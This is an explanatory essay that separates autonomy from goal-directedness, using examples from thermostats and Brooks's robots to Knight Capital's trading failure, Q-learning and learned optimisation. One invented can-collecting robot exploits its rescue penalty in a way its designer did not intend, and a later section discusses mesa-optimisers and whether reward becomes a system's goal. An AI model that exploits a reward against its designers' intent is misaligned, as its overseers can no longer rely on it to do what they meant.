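# Acting without goals: how AI systems operate independently, and what goal-directed planning changes

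## Acting, acting independently and having a goal

An AI system acts autonomously when no person chooses or approves each of its actions. It is goal-directed when it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, so its actions change when reaching that outcome requires different ones. People often confuse the two, and current definitions encourage this. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals and can interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight", which combines both properties in one term. But a system can have either property without the other. A thermostat heats a house all winter without supervision or planning, while a route planner works out the best way across a city but a person does the driving.

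The difference matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An unattended thermostat can do harm if it breaks and lets the pipes freeze, but much of the field's worry is about systems that pursue goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), for example, says that a system that competently pursues a goal may become dangerous in conditions its designers did not anticipate.

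### The agent loop

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors or a screen. Perceiving and acting form a loop. The agent receives an observation, and its policy maps what it has observed so far to its next action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly for other reasons, and the next observation reflects some of that change.

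A policy can be as short as one line. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on if the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. A policy can also be an enormous table, or a long computation that runs before every action.

Almost anything counts as an agent under this definition. Russell and Norvig include even a clock, as a degenerate agent with no observations, because they mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science and settle on a stricter one, under which an entity that pursues no goal is not an agent. The word itself matters little, but calling a machine an agent in the strict sense already assumes that it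 has a goal, which is what we want to find out. The wide sense is more useful here because it requires only that an agent sense and act, and leaves open whether it has a goal.

### Two senses of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and treat it as a matter of degree. Their scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, has six levels. At level 1, the system carries out a single task alone while a person directly oversees everything else. At level 3, it handles most tasks but still needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. They use a separate scale for goals, which runs from systems with no goal, through systems that pursue one goal fairly directly, to systems that generate their own goals. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks,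 also distinguishes autonomy, meaning how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, meaning how well it scores on tests. It adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

An older sense of "autonomous" still causes confusion. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than its designer's built-in knowledge, determines its behaviour. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found that many writers on AI agents still rely on this idea. Russell and Norvig illustrate it with the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. No one supervises the beetle, so it is fully autonomous in the everyday sense, but it cannot adapt when a built-in assumption fails.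 Russell and Norvig acknowledge the everyday sense in a footnote ("not under the immediate control of a human"), and this is the relevant sense for questions of oversight.

### Four machines

Russell and Norvig use a pocket calculator's square-root function as an example of a simple agent, with keystrokes as the observation and the displayed number as the action. The program starts from a guess and improves it until the square of the guess matches the input almost exactly. The calculator is not goal-directed, because the program never compares what would follow in the world from displaying one number or another, although its repeated improvement of the guess could be seen as a kind of striving. It is also not autonomous, because it does nothing until a person presses a key.

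A thermostat acts autonomously but does not plan. Once someone has set the dial, it switches the heater on and off for months without anyone's approval. It has no estimate of how quickly the room warms, or even of what the heater does, so it cannot compare switching on now with switching on in ten minutes. It is a reactive system, meaning that its next action follows from its current input (and, in other reactive systems, from some stored state) without any comparison of possible futures.

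Satellite navigation has the opposite combination. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave the example of Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Karnofsky divided such programs into two steps. The first calculates which action would do best on some measure. In the second, a "tool" displays the answer, whereas an "agent", in Karnofsky's narrower use of the word, carries it out. The first step can be identical in both.

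Karnofsky denied that Google Maps as a whole seeks to maximise anything. This seems right, since the software does not choose its wording for its effect on a reluctant driver. But it does choose the route for its predicted result, and a traffic jam changes that choice. So part of the software makes goal-directed choices, even though a person does the driving.

The fourth machine is an agent built from a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes gradually to improve the function's outputs. Developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a computer interface, so that its output causes actions and the results return to it as input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes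 such agents as making plans and pursuing goals, often ones that a user has stated in ordinary language, with much less human oversight than earlier systems needed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that crashes. The agent may read the code, write a plan, edit a file and run the tests, then try a different edit if the tests still fail. Nobody approves the individual steps, and the agent changes them according to what seems likely to make the tests pass, so it appears to be both autonomous and goal-directed. But a written plan is only weak evidence that the agent compared possible futures, since a language model can produce plan-like text simply because such text was common in its training material.

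### The designer's goal and the system's goal

Every one of these machines, including the calculator, serves somebody's purpose, so asking what a system is for is a poor test of whether it has a goal. Russell and Norvig note that the goals by which a designer judges an agent "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent". Their skeleton program for an agent contains a memory and a procedure for choosing actions, but no goal. The person judging the agent applies the measure of success from outside the program.

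A designer's goal is the outcome someone built or trained the system to achieve. A system's own goal is something inside it that specifies an outcome and that it uses to select actions. Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system has a goal of its own because, as Karnofsky remarks, one could fit a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a score) to any set of actions.

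A thermostat's set temperature is a borderline case of a goal. It resembles a goal in that it is physically in the device, enters into every choice, and can be changed to redirect the behaviour, much as a new destination redirects a route planner. But it works only as a threshold. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the heater is altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would not adapt. In a cold room it would switch the device on, the room would get colder, and the device would stay on. If the designers had known of the change, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent, in their own demanding sense of the word, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from their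 makers.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. A thermostat gets some feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but it cannot revise anything in response, and the paper classifies it as a "delegated system" rather than an agent. The set temperature could still be called a goal in a minimal sense, but one could not expect it to give the thermostat the flexibility that a goal gives a system able to predict the results of its actions.

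### Four designs for an agent

Russell and Norvig use an automated taxi to explain how to build in that flexibility. The crudest design is a table that lists the right action for every possible history of observations. They reject it partly because a table for chess alone would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, and a designer would take very long to fill it in. Because every answer is built in, the agent also could not adapt if the environment changed unexpectedly. Even with a learning mechanism, it would take far too long to learn the right values for all the entries. They then set out four designs that could work.

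A simple reflex agent replaces the table with condition–action rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake." The rules use only the current observation, which is fast and often good enough, but they fail whenever that observation leaves out something important. On some older cars, for instance, a single camera image does not show whether the red lights at the back are brake lights, so the taxi has to compare the image with the previous one.

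A reflex agent with stored state can make that comparison. It keeps a running description of the world, including parts that are out of sight, such as a car in the next lane that the driver last saw in the mirror. To keep the description current, it needs information about how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer than it was a moment ago) and about what its own actions do. This second design therefore contains a good part of a world model, meaning information a system can use to predict the result of each available action. But it uses that information only to work out the current state of the world, and it still selects its actions by rules.

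A goal-based agent adds a description of desirable situations and uses the same predictions to choose actions that lead to them. At a junction, the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the correct choice depends on the passenger's destination. The agent predicts where each option leads and takes one that reaches the goal. Sometimes a single action is enough, but often the agent must compare whole sequences of turns. This is planning, a branch of AI about as old as the field itself. Russell and Norvig call this kind of choice "fundamentally different" from following rules, because a reflex agent's designer works out the correct action beforehand, while a goal-based agent works it out when it has to choose.

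A goal-based taxi is easier to adapt than a reflex taxi, though reasoning from a goal can look like a wasteful way to arrive at "brake when the car in front brakes". If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi only has to update its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour adjusts. For the reflex taxi, a programmer has to rewrite many rules. The same is true when the destination changes.

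Goals are still crude because they only sort situations into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Many routes reach the airport, for example, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A utility-based agent assigns each situation a number, called its utility. It can then trade speed against safety when it cannot have both, and weigh each goal's chance of success against its importance when no goal is certain to be achieved.

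### States, rewards and horizons

Researchers usually write the loop in the notation of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher numerical reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains the notation. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, and the agent takes an action *a*. The transition probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that the next state will be *s′*, given *s* and *a*. The agent also receives a reward, a single number *R*, and in the simplest case its task is to make the expected sum *R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *R*<sub>*T*</sub> as large as possible. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count, here *T*, and a system with a horizon of one step is called myopic.

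The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. It earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 points if its battery runs out and people have to rescue and recharge it.

To illustrate how the horizon changes the robot's choice with invented numbers, suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average, waiting brings in half a can, and a search on a low battery ends half the time in a rescue, which scores −3. With a low battery and a horizon of one step, searching is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, recharging 0 and waiting 0.5, so the myopic robot waits. It will never recharge, because recharging brings no immediate reward. With a horizon of two steps, recharging and then searching yields 2 points, while waiting twice yields only 1, so the robot recharges.

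Sutton and Barto treat the reward as the formal expression of the agent's goal. This is a fair description of the task, but the trained system need not contain any expression of a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the thermostat begins by switching at random, and over many rounds of reward it settles on a sensible policy such as the 70-degree rule. That rule refers to a temperature and a heater, but not to the reward that shaped it.

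Two hypothetical can-collecting robots work in the same office without anyone approving their moves. One has a two-entry table, with "search" for a high battery and "recharge" for a low one. The other stores the transition probabilities and rewards and, before each move, compares the possible sequences three steps ahead. Both robots have policies, since a policy can be a lookup table or a search process according to the opening chapter of the same textbook, *Introduction*. With the numbers above, and an even chance that a search on a high battery leaves it low, the two robots make the same choices.

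Then the charger breaks, and both robots receive a signal that it has. The first robot's table has no entry for the signal, so it keeps sending the robot to the dead charger. The second robot corrects one probability and recalculates. Over three steps, waiting is now worth 1.5 points and searching about 1.6, so it goes out searching on a low battery. The risk of running flat is now worth taking because the people who rescue the robot also refill its battery. No one wrote that rule, and whoever set the penalty of 3 points presumably meant to discourage it. Both robots had the same freedom to act throughout, but only the second compared possible futures.

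## Systems that act by fixed rules

The robot with the two-entry table needed only two rules to work alone until its charger broke and it drove to the dead charger anyway. Condition–action rules can keep a machine busy for hours because each action changes what the sensors detect, and the new reading triggers the next rule. The resulting behaviour can look much more intricate than the rules. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks illustrates this with an example from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, in which an ant's path across a beach is complicated more because of the beach than because of the ant.

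### Brooks's layered robots

Before the mid-1980s, mobile robots mostly worked in stages. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through the model and drove along it. Brooks describes such robots as painfully slow, even in surroundings simplified for them. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the model that the planner needed, rather than into planning itself.

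Brooks's alternative was to have the robot keep checking its sensors instead of relying on a full model. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the first machine built this way, which was about 17 inches wide and carried a ring of twelve sonars. Its control system was a network of small modules, each a simple program that read messages on its input wires and sent messages on its output wires. The modules had no shared memory and no central controller. They formed three layers that ran at the same time, and Brooks got each layer working before adding the next.

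The bottom layer avoids obstacles. It turns the sonar readings into a rough map of the robot's surroundings, and one module stops the robot if something is directly ahead. Another module treats every obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushes four times as hard as an object two metres away. The module adds up the pushes, and if the total is large enough, the robot turns and drives in the direction of the combined push. With only this layer running, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until somebody came near. Two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives.

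The middle layer makes the robot wander by generating a new heading every ten seconds or so. A module called Avoid treats this heading as a pull and combines it with the pushes from the bottom layer, producing a direction that roughly follows the heading but bends around obstacles. Avoid's command then replaces the bottom layer's command to flee on its way to the motors. Brooks called this kind of override suppression, and the whole design the subsumption architecture. The bottom layer keeps running unchanged, and its emergency stop still works. If the middle layer sends nothing for a while, the bottom layer's commands reach the motors again.

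The top layer makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module blocks the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. The search yields an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Another module then sends headings to Avoid, replacing the random ones, until the robot is close enough to its target according to its wheel measurements. When people walked in front of the robot, it detoured and still reached its target.

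The robot's two lower layers held no plan or explicit goal, but the top layer stored a target, and Brooks (1991) acknowledges that it selected a goal and was not purely reactive. The top layer did not compare ways of reaching the target, so when a sonar error placed the target behind a wall, the robot drove towards it until the pull of the target and the push of the wall almost cancelled out. Avoid then issued no heading, and the robot sat still, in Brooks's words "defeated by the obstacle". A planner with a map could have looked for a door, but this robot moved again only because the rule about idleness triggered a new scan, which gave it a different target.

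### Herbert, the can collector

The laboratory's second robot, Herbert, took the reactive approach further. Its task was to find a soda can, pick it up and bring it back to where the robot had started. Its control system stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviour sent no messages to one another. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes over 40 of these modules, which it calls "behaviors", running on 24 processors. When their commands conflicted, a fixed order of priority determined which one reached the motors.

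Because the modules sent each other no messages, each step of the task had to start from something the sensors could detect. A laser scanner picked out a can-like object, and Herbert drove until its arm was in front of the object. The modules that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped turning. Sensors on the arm guided the hand until the can was between its two fingers. There the can broke an infrared beam, which made the hand close, and the closed hand made the arm retract. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract just as if the robot had found the can itself.

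Herbert got back in a similar way. It had one set of navigation rules for the way out and another for the way back, with rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It chose between the sets by the gap between its fingers, which depended on whether it was holding a can. The can served as a memory, so Herbert could retrace its path without storing a route.

Brooks reports that observers easily credited Herbert with planning paths and building maps, although it did neither. A system's behavior can thus mislead observers about how it works. Someone who watched Herbert go out, find a can and bring it home would have had good reason to think that it wanted the can, or at least that some part of it represented having the can as a goal.

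Accounts differ on how well Herbert worked. According to Brooks, it reliably found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up over 100 times, navigated for many hours, and "in one finale" did everything together. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Gat designed a competing architecture, but the two accounts are compatible if the separate skills worked well and the full sequence rarely did. Some of the trouble was mechanical, since Herbert's chips came loose from their sockets at least every 15 minutes on average. Herbert is good evidence that fixed rules can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but much weaker evidence that they can do so dependably.

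### What Brooks rejected

Brooks had a reputation for wanting robots with no internal picture of the world, and some of his own phrasing encouraged that reputation. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes an earlier paper in which Brooks wrote that for such robots "There are no choices to be made" and that the state of the world largely determines what they do.

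In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks calls the criticism invalid. He explains that he rejected both AI's traditional way of representing the world, with a central store of symbols for objects and facts, and explicit representations of goals inside the machine. He allowed partial models, in which a layer extracts only the aspects of the world that matter to its own task.

A robot can do quite a lot with a partial model. Brooks gives the example of Toto, a robot by Maja Mataric that wandered around offices and built a map out of landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each landmark had its own unit in the network, linked to the units for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the unit for the destination. The activation spread from unit to unit, adding up distances, until it reached the unit for Toto's current position and indicated which direction to take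 for the shortest route. Brooks concludes that such systems can form predictions, plans and goals of a kind without a central representation.

This seems right, and it means that Toto, unlike Herbert, plans. Selecting the shortest route before moving is planning, even if no single module controls the selection. So a layered design does not by itself show that a robot has no goal, because that depends on what the layers compute.

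Working without plans caused mostly practical problems. Gat notes that a purely reactive robot can drive into a wall when its sonar signal glances off the surface and fails to return, even if it detected the wall a moment earlier. Small changes to a low layer could also force engineers to redesign the whole controller, because the higher layers interfered with the low layer's inner workings. Gat's own robot Tooth, which collected styrofoam cups and took them to a light, ran dozens of trials without failing. It also used stored rules, though in a more modular design, and engineers had to rewrite its program to give it a different task. Several groups responded to these problems by putting a slow planner above the fast reactive control.

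### The $23 million book

Many fixed-rule programs now act in markets, where they react partly to other programs. In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies at more than a million dollars each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Eisen describes watching the two prices for days and working out the rules behind them.

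The sellers went by the names profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made it very slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of nearly 27%. If *b*<sub>0</sub> is the price at the start, the price after *n* rounds is *b*<sub>0</sub> × 1.2684<sup>*n*</sup>.

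When the laboratory first looked, one copy cost $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook's cost $2,198,177.95, according to nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). One round of repricing raises bordeebook's price to about $2.79 million, and a second raises it to $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen recorded at the end of the next day. After five rounds it is $7.2 million. After ten, the formula gives a price within $50 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. The difference comes from rounding in the multipliers.

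Both rules make sense on their own. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. The explanation he prefers for bordeebook is that it had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a price well above the competition. But each program treated the other's price as a fact about the market, even though its own last price change had partly determined that price. Neither program predicted the other's response or had an estimate of what anyone would pay for a book about flies. Eisen notes that they also lacked a basic sanity check on their prices.

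A spiral of this kind needs only two multipliers whose product is greater than 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product would have been about 0.9993. The programs would have lowered the price slightly every day, and without a minimum price, nothing in the rules would have stopped them.

The price spiral ended when somebody noticed it. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Under the old pair of rules, prices would have passed the record again in about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, but profnath stopped matching prices, as The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported soon afterwards. By then, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger bookseller had one in better condition for $197.67.

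### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The pricing spiral did its sellers little harm beyond embarrassment, because nobody had to buy the book. On 1 August 2012, a rule that was hardly more complicated cost the American brokerage Knight Capital over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings.

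The system at fault was a router, a program that fills a customer's order (the "parent") by sending one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, for example, the router might send several orders for a few hundred each. In an old part of the router called Power Peg, a counter added up the shares already traded, and the code stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In effect, the rule was "while the order is not yet full, send another child order".

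Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg could still send orders, but the part of the rule that stopped it no longer had any effect. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code.

In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on-off setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders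 in rapid succession without registering that the parent orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded the fills, but this information did not reach the router.

Knight's faulty code processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned them into over 4 million executed trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second and almost 19,000 per customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

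Several simple checks could have prevented or limited this. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block an order. The main risk-monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen. It raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

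The attempt to fix the problem made it worse. While the router was still trading, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so the flag now started the old code there too. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million in what it called the first case under its market access rule (press release, 2013).

### How rule-based systems fail

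Speed and access, much more than the sophistication of the software, explain why Knight lost $460 million while the pricing programs only produced an absurdly overpriced book. The pricing programs did one multiplication a day and could only change a number on a web page. Knight's router acted more than a thousand times a second, with direct access to the exchanges and the firm's money behind every order. The SEC has similarly warned that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Neither system checked whether its owner would have found its output reasonable.

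Both systems also did exactly what their rules specified. Bordeebook's program would have applied its 27% markup to a price of ten dollars or ten billion. This makes such failures easier to explain than those of more flexible systems, at least once someone has found the relevant rule. Eisen could predict the next day's price to several digits without seeing any code. The SEC named specific precautions that could have prevented Knight's losses, such as having a second person check the installation or retesting Power Peg after the 2005 change.

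A fixed-rule system also does not work out another way to reach a result when something blocks it. Brooks's first robot did recover after getting stuck at the wall, and plenty of ordinary software retries a failed connection, but only because a designer foresaw the obstacle and wrote a rule for it. When no rule applies, the system stops or repeats itself.

The same holds when the obstacle is a person trying to switch the system off. The flag fully explains why removing the new code at Knight led to more bad orders, though this might look like resistance. Knight's staff had trouble stopping the router because they did not know which part was faulty, and nothing in the router treated their efforts as a threat to its trading. Once it stopped sending orders, there was nothing else to contain, but Knight still had to bear the loss on the billions of dollars' worth of positions it had already taken.

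None of this makes fixed rules safe, because people have to anticipate the cases that the rules and checks must handle. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and ten months later the router still had no adequate check on its outgoing orders.

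## Systems that act by learned response

Knight's programmers had to foresee every case their router would meet, and they missed one. Training removes part of that burden because developers no longer write the rules. Instead, they choose a form for the policy, usually a neural network, and a way to score its outputs, and training adjusts the policy towards better scores. The trained policy can be much subtler than anything a programmer would write, and it can work even if nobody knows its rules.

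A policy produced this way may still only respond, with the network using a fixed calculation to turn each input into an action. The behaviour can look purposeful because training kept whatever led to good results. If possible futures were compared at all, the person who supplied the examples may have done it.

### Copying a driver

In imitation, the most direct kind of training, developers record what a skilled person does in each situation and train a network to do the same. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used imitation to train a network called ALVINN to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version whose input is a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. Each of the 960 pixels connects to all five intermediate units, and each of those connects to all 30 output units, which represent steering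 directions from sharp left to sharp right. The policy therefore consists of about 5,000 adjustable connection strengths, or weights. The van steers towards the middle of the most active group of outputs.

During training, a person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the computer paired each image with the driver's steering direction. A procedure called back-propagation calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the gap between the network's output and the driver's choice, then adjusted the weights to narrow the gap. After about five minutes, the network could steer by itself at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, even on parts of the road that were not in its training images. It also learned which visual cues to use, with its intermediate units coming to respond to painted lines on a lined highway and to the road's edges on single-lane roads.

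Good drivers stay in the middle of the road, so their driving never showed the network how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore had the computer make 14 copies of each image, shifted sideways as if the van were up to 1.75 metres off course, and adjust the steering direction for each. The network learned only to match images of an off-centre road with steering that happened to lead back to the middle, though a passenger might well have thought the trained van was trying to stay there.

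An earlier version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* in 1988, shows even more clearly that the foresight went into preparing the training data. It learned from 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The network only had to learn which curve went with which image.

The network also never received the driver's destination. At a fork, the 1988 version could output two very different directions, one for each branch, and swing between them. It could have steered along either branch, but choosing between them depends on where the driver wants to go. Pomerleau planned to leave such choices to separate modules with a map and a route planner.

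Later imitation systems kept the basic design. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained a network to turn raw pixels from one front-facing camera into steering commands, using the human driver's steering angle as the only training signal. The network has no separate planning step, unlike systems that divide driving into lane detection, path planning and control.

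### Learning which actions pay

Imitation needs someone who already knows what to do. Model-free reinforcement learning needs only a score. It learns from experience which actions pay off, without building a world model for planning. Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known method, Q-learning, in 1989. It stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the system takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After every step it updates one value:

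*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*R* + γ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

On the right, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate and *R* is the reward just received. The system is now in a new state *s′*, and max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest value stored for any action there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum *R* + γ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is a new estimate that uses one more step of experience. The brackets contain the new estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference added to the stored value.

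The can-collecting robot shows how this can produce behaviour that looks far-sighted. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, and let all the values start at zero. Recharging earns no reward, so the first trip to the charger leaves its value at zero. Then the robot searches on a high battery, finds two cans and still has a high battery. The value of that search rises to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The next time the robot recharges, it arrives in a state whose best action is worth 0.2, so the value of recharging rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Value has spread backwards from searching to recharging.

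With the same invented probabilities as before, the values eventually settle near these figures:

| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13.8 | 12.9 | – |
| Low | 11.3 | 11.7 | 12.4 |

When its battery is low, the robot now recharges, although recharging has never earned it a point. It looks up three numbers, one for each action, and takes the action with the largest. Each number estimates future reward, so this is arguably already a choice based on expected results. But the value for recharging, 12.4, does not show why recharging is worth so much. The robot cannot work out from it that a charged battery lets it collect cans, or that the value depends on a working charger.

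To learn good values, the robot also has to keep trying actions that currently look worse. Q-learning's "max" term leaves out these exploratory moves and values each action as if the best possible behaviour will follow from the next step on. In a standard demonstration, a program has to cross a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for each fall. Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, and its values are correct for a program that never moves at random. During training, however, the program makes some of its moves at random, so it keeps falling off.

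A table doesn't work when there are too many states to list, as in a video game where every screen is different. Google DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network that estimates the values, and the resulting system learned to play Atari 2600 games at the level of human experts.

### What training leaves behind

Q-learning searches for a good policy and produces a table that does no searching itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) generalises this distinction, separating what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Its example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because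 a person searched for a design that would, but does no searching itself. The paper describes plants similarly, as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it produces its results, not on how good they are. Training can also produce a network that plans internally, and researchers have found evidence of this in some networks, but the training procedure does not require it.

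Hubinger and colleagues also point out that after training, a system's actions no longer depend on the training objective. If someone disconnected the reward counter from the trained can-collecting robot, it would go on searching and recharging as before.

For the same reason, a reward need not become the trained system's goal. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of rewarding an agent for picking up trash. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the pick-up, such as those for recognising trash, moving towards it and putting it away. None of these has to refer to reward. Turner makes the stronger claim that deep reinforcement learning agents (those built from neural networks) will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

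The writer gwern disagrees and, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Whether reward is the target depends partly on the system's design. The planning robot described earlier stores the rewards and uses them to score every sequence of moves, so reward plainly is its target. A steering network trained by imitation involves no reward at all. A Q-table is somewhere in between, since its numbers estimate future reward but cannot be used to find a new way to get it. It therefore seems safe to say that reward need not be the target. The stronger claim that it will not be is a prediction about what large networks learn, and the way reward acts on a network does not rule out that some of them come to represent reward and pursue it.

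### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a similar problem interpreting the behavior of rats. As long as food stays attractive, a rat pressing a lever for it looks the same whether it expects the food and wants it, or the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. The review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* calls the first a goal-directed action, which the animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory, and the second a habit.

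Another review, *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts how researchers in the 1980s began to separate them by making the outcome worthless. In an early experiment, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such sessions, none of the injected rats would eat the pellets. The next day the lever was back, but pressing it delivered nothing. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start.

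The experimenters had to disconnect the lever because, if pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The rats had never experienced pressing followed by nausea, so they apparently combined two separate facts, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. This is the usual explanation, though not every psychologist accepts it.

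More training changed the result. Adams (1982) compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Making the pellets repellent sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second, which if anything pressed more vigorously. So the same behaviour can begin as a goal-directed action and become a habit with practice.

Researchers can also run the test by letting animals have their fill of the reward instead of using poison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice earned one flavour of a nutritional drink by pressing a lever. Before each test they drank freely for 45 minutes. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned, and on another day a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour the lever had delivered than after drinking the other. They had drunk similar amounts on both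 days, so general fullness does not explain the difference.

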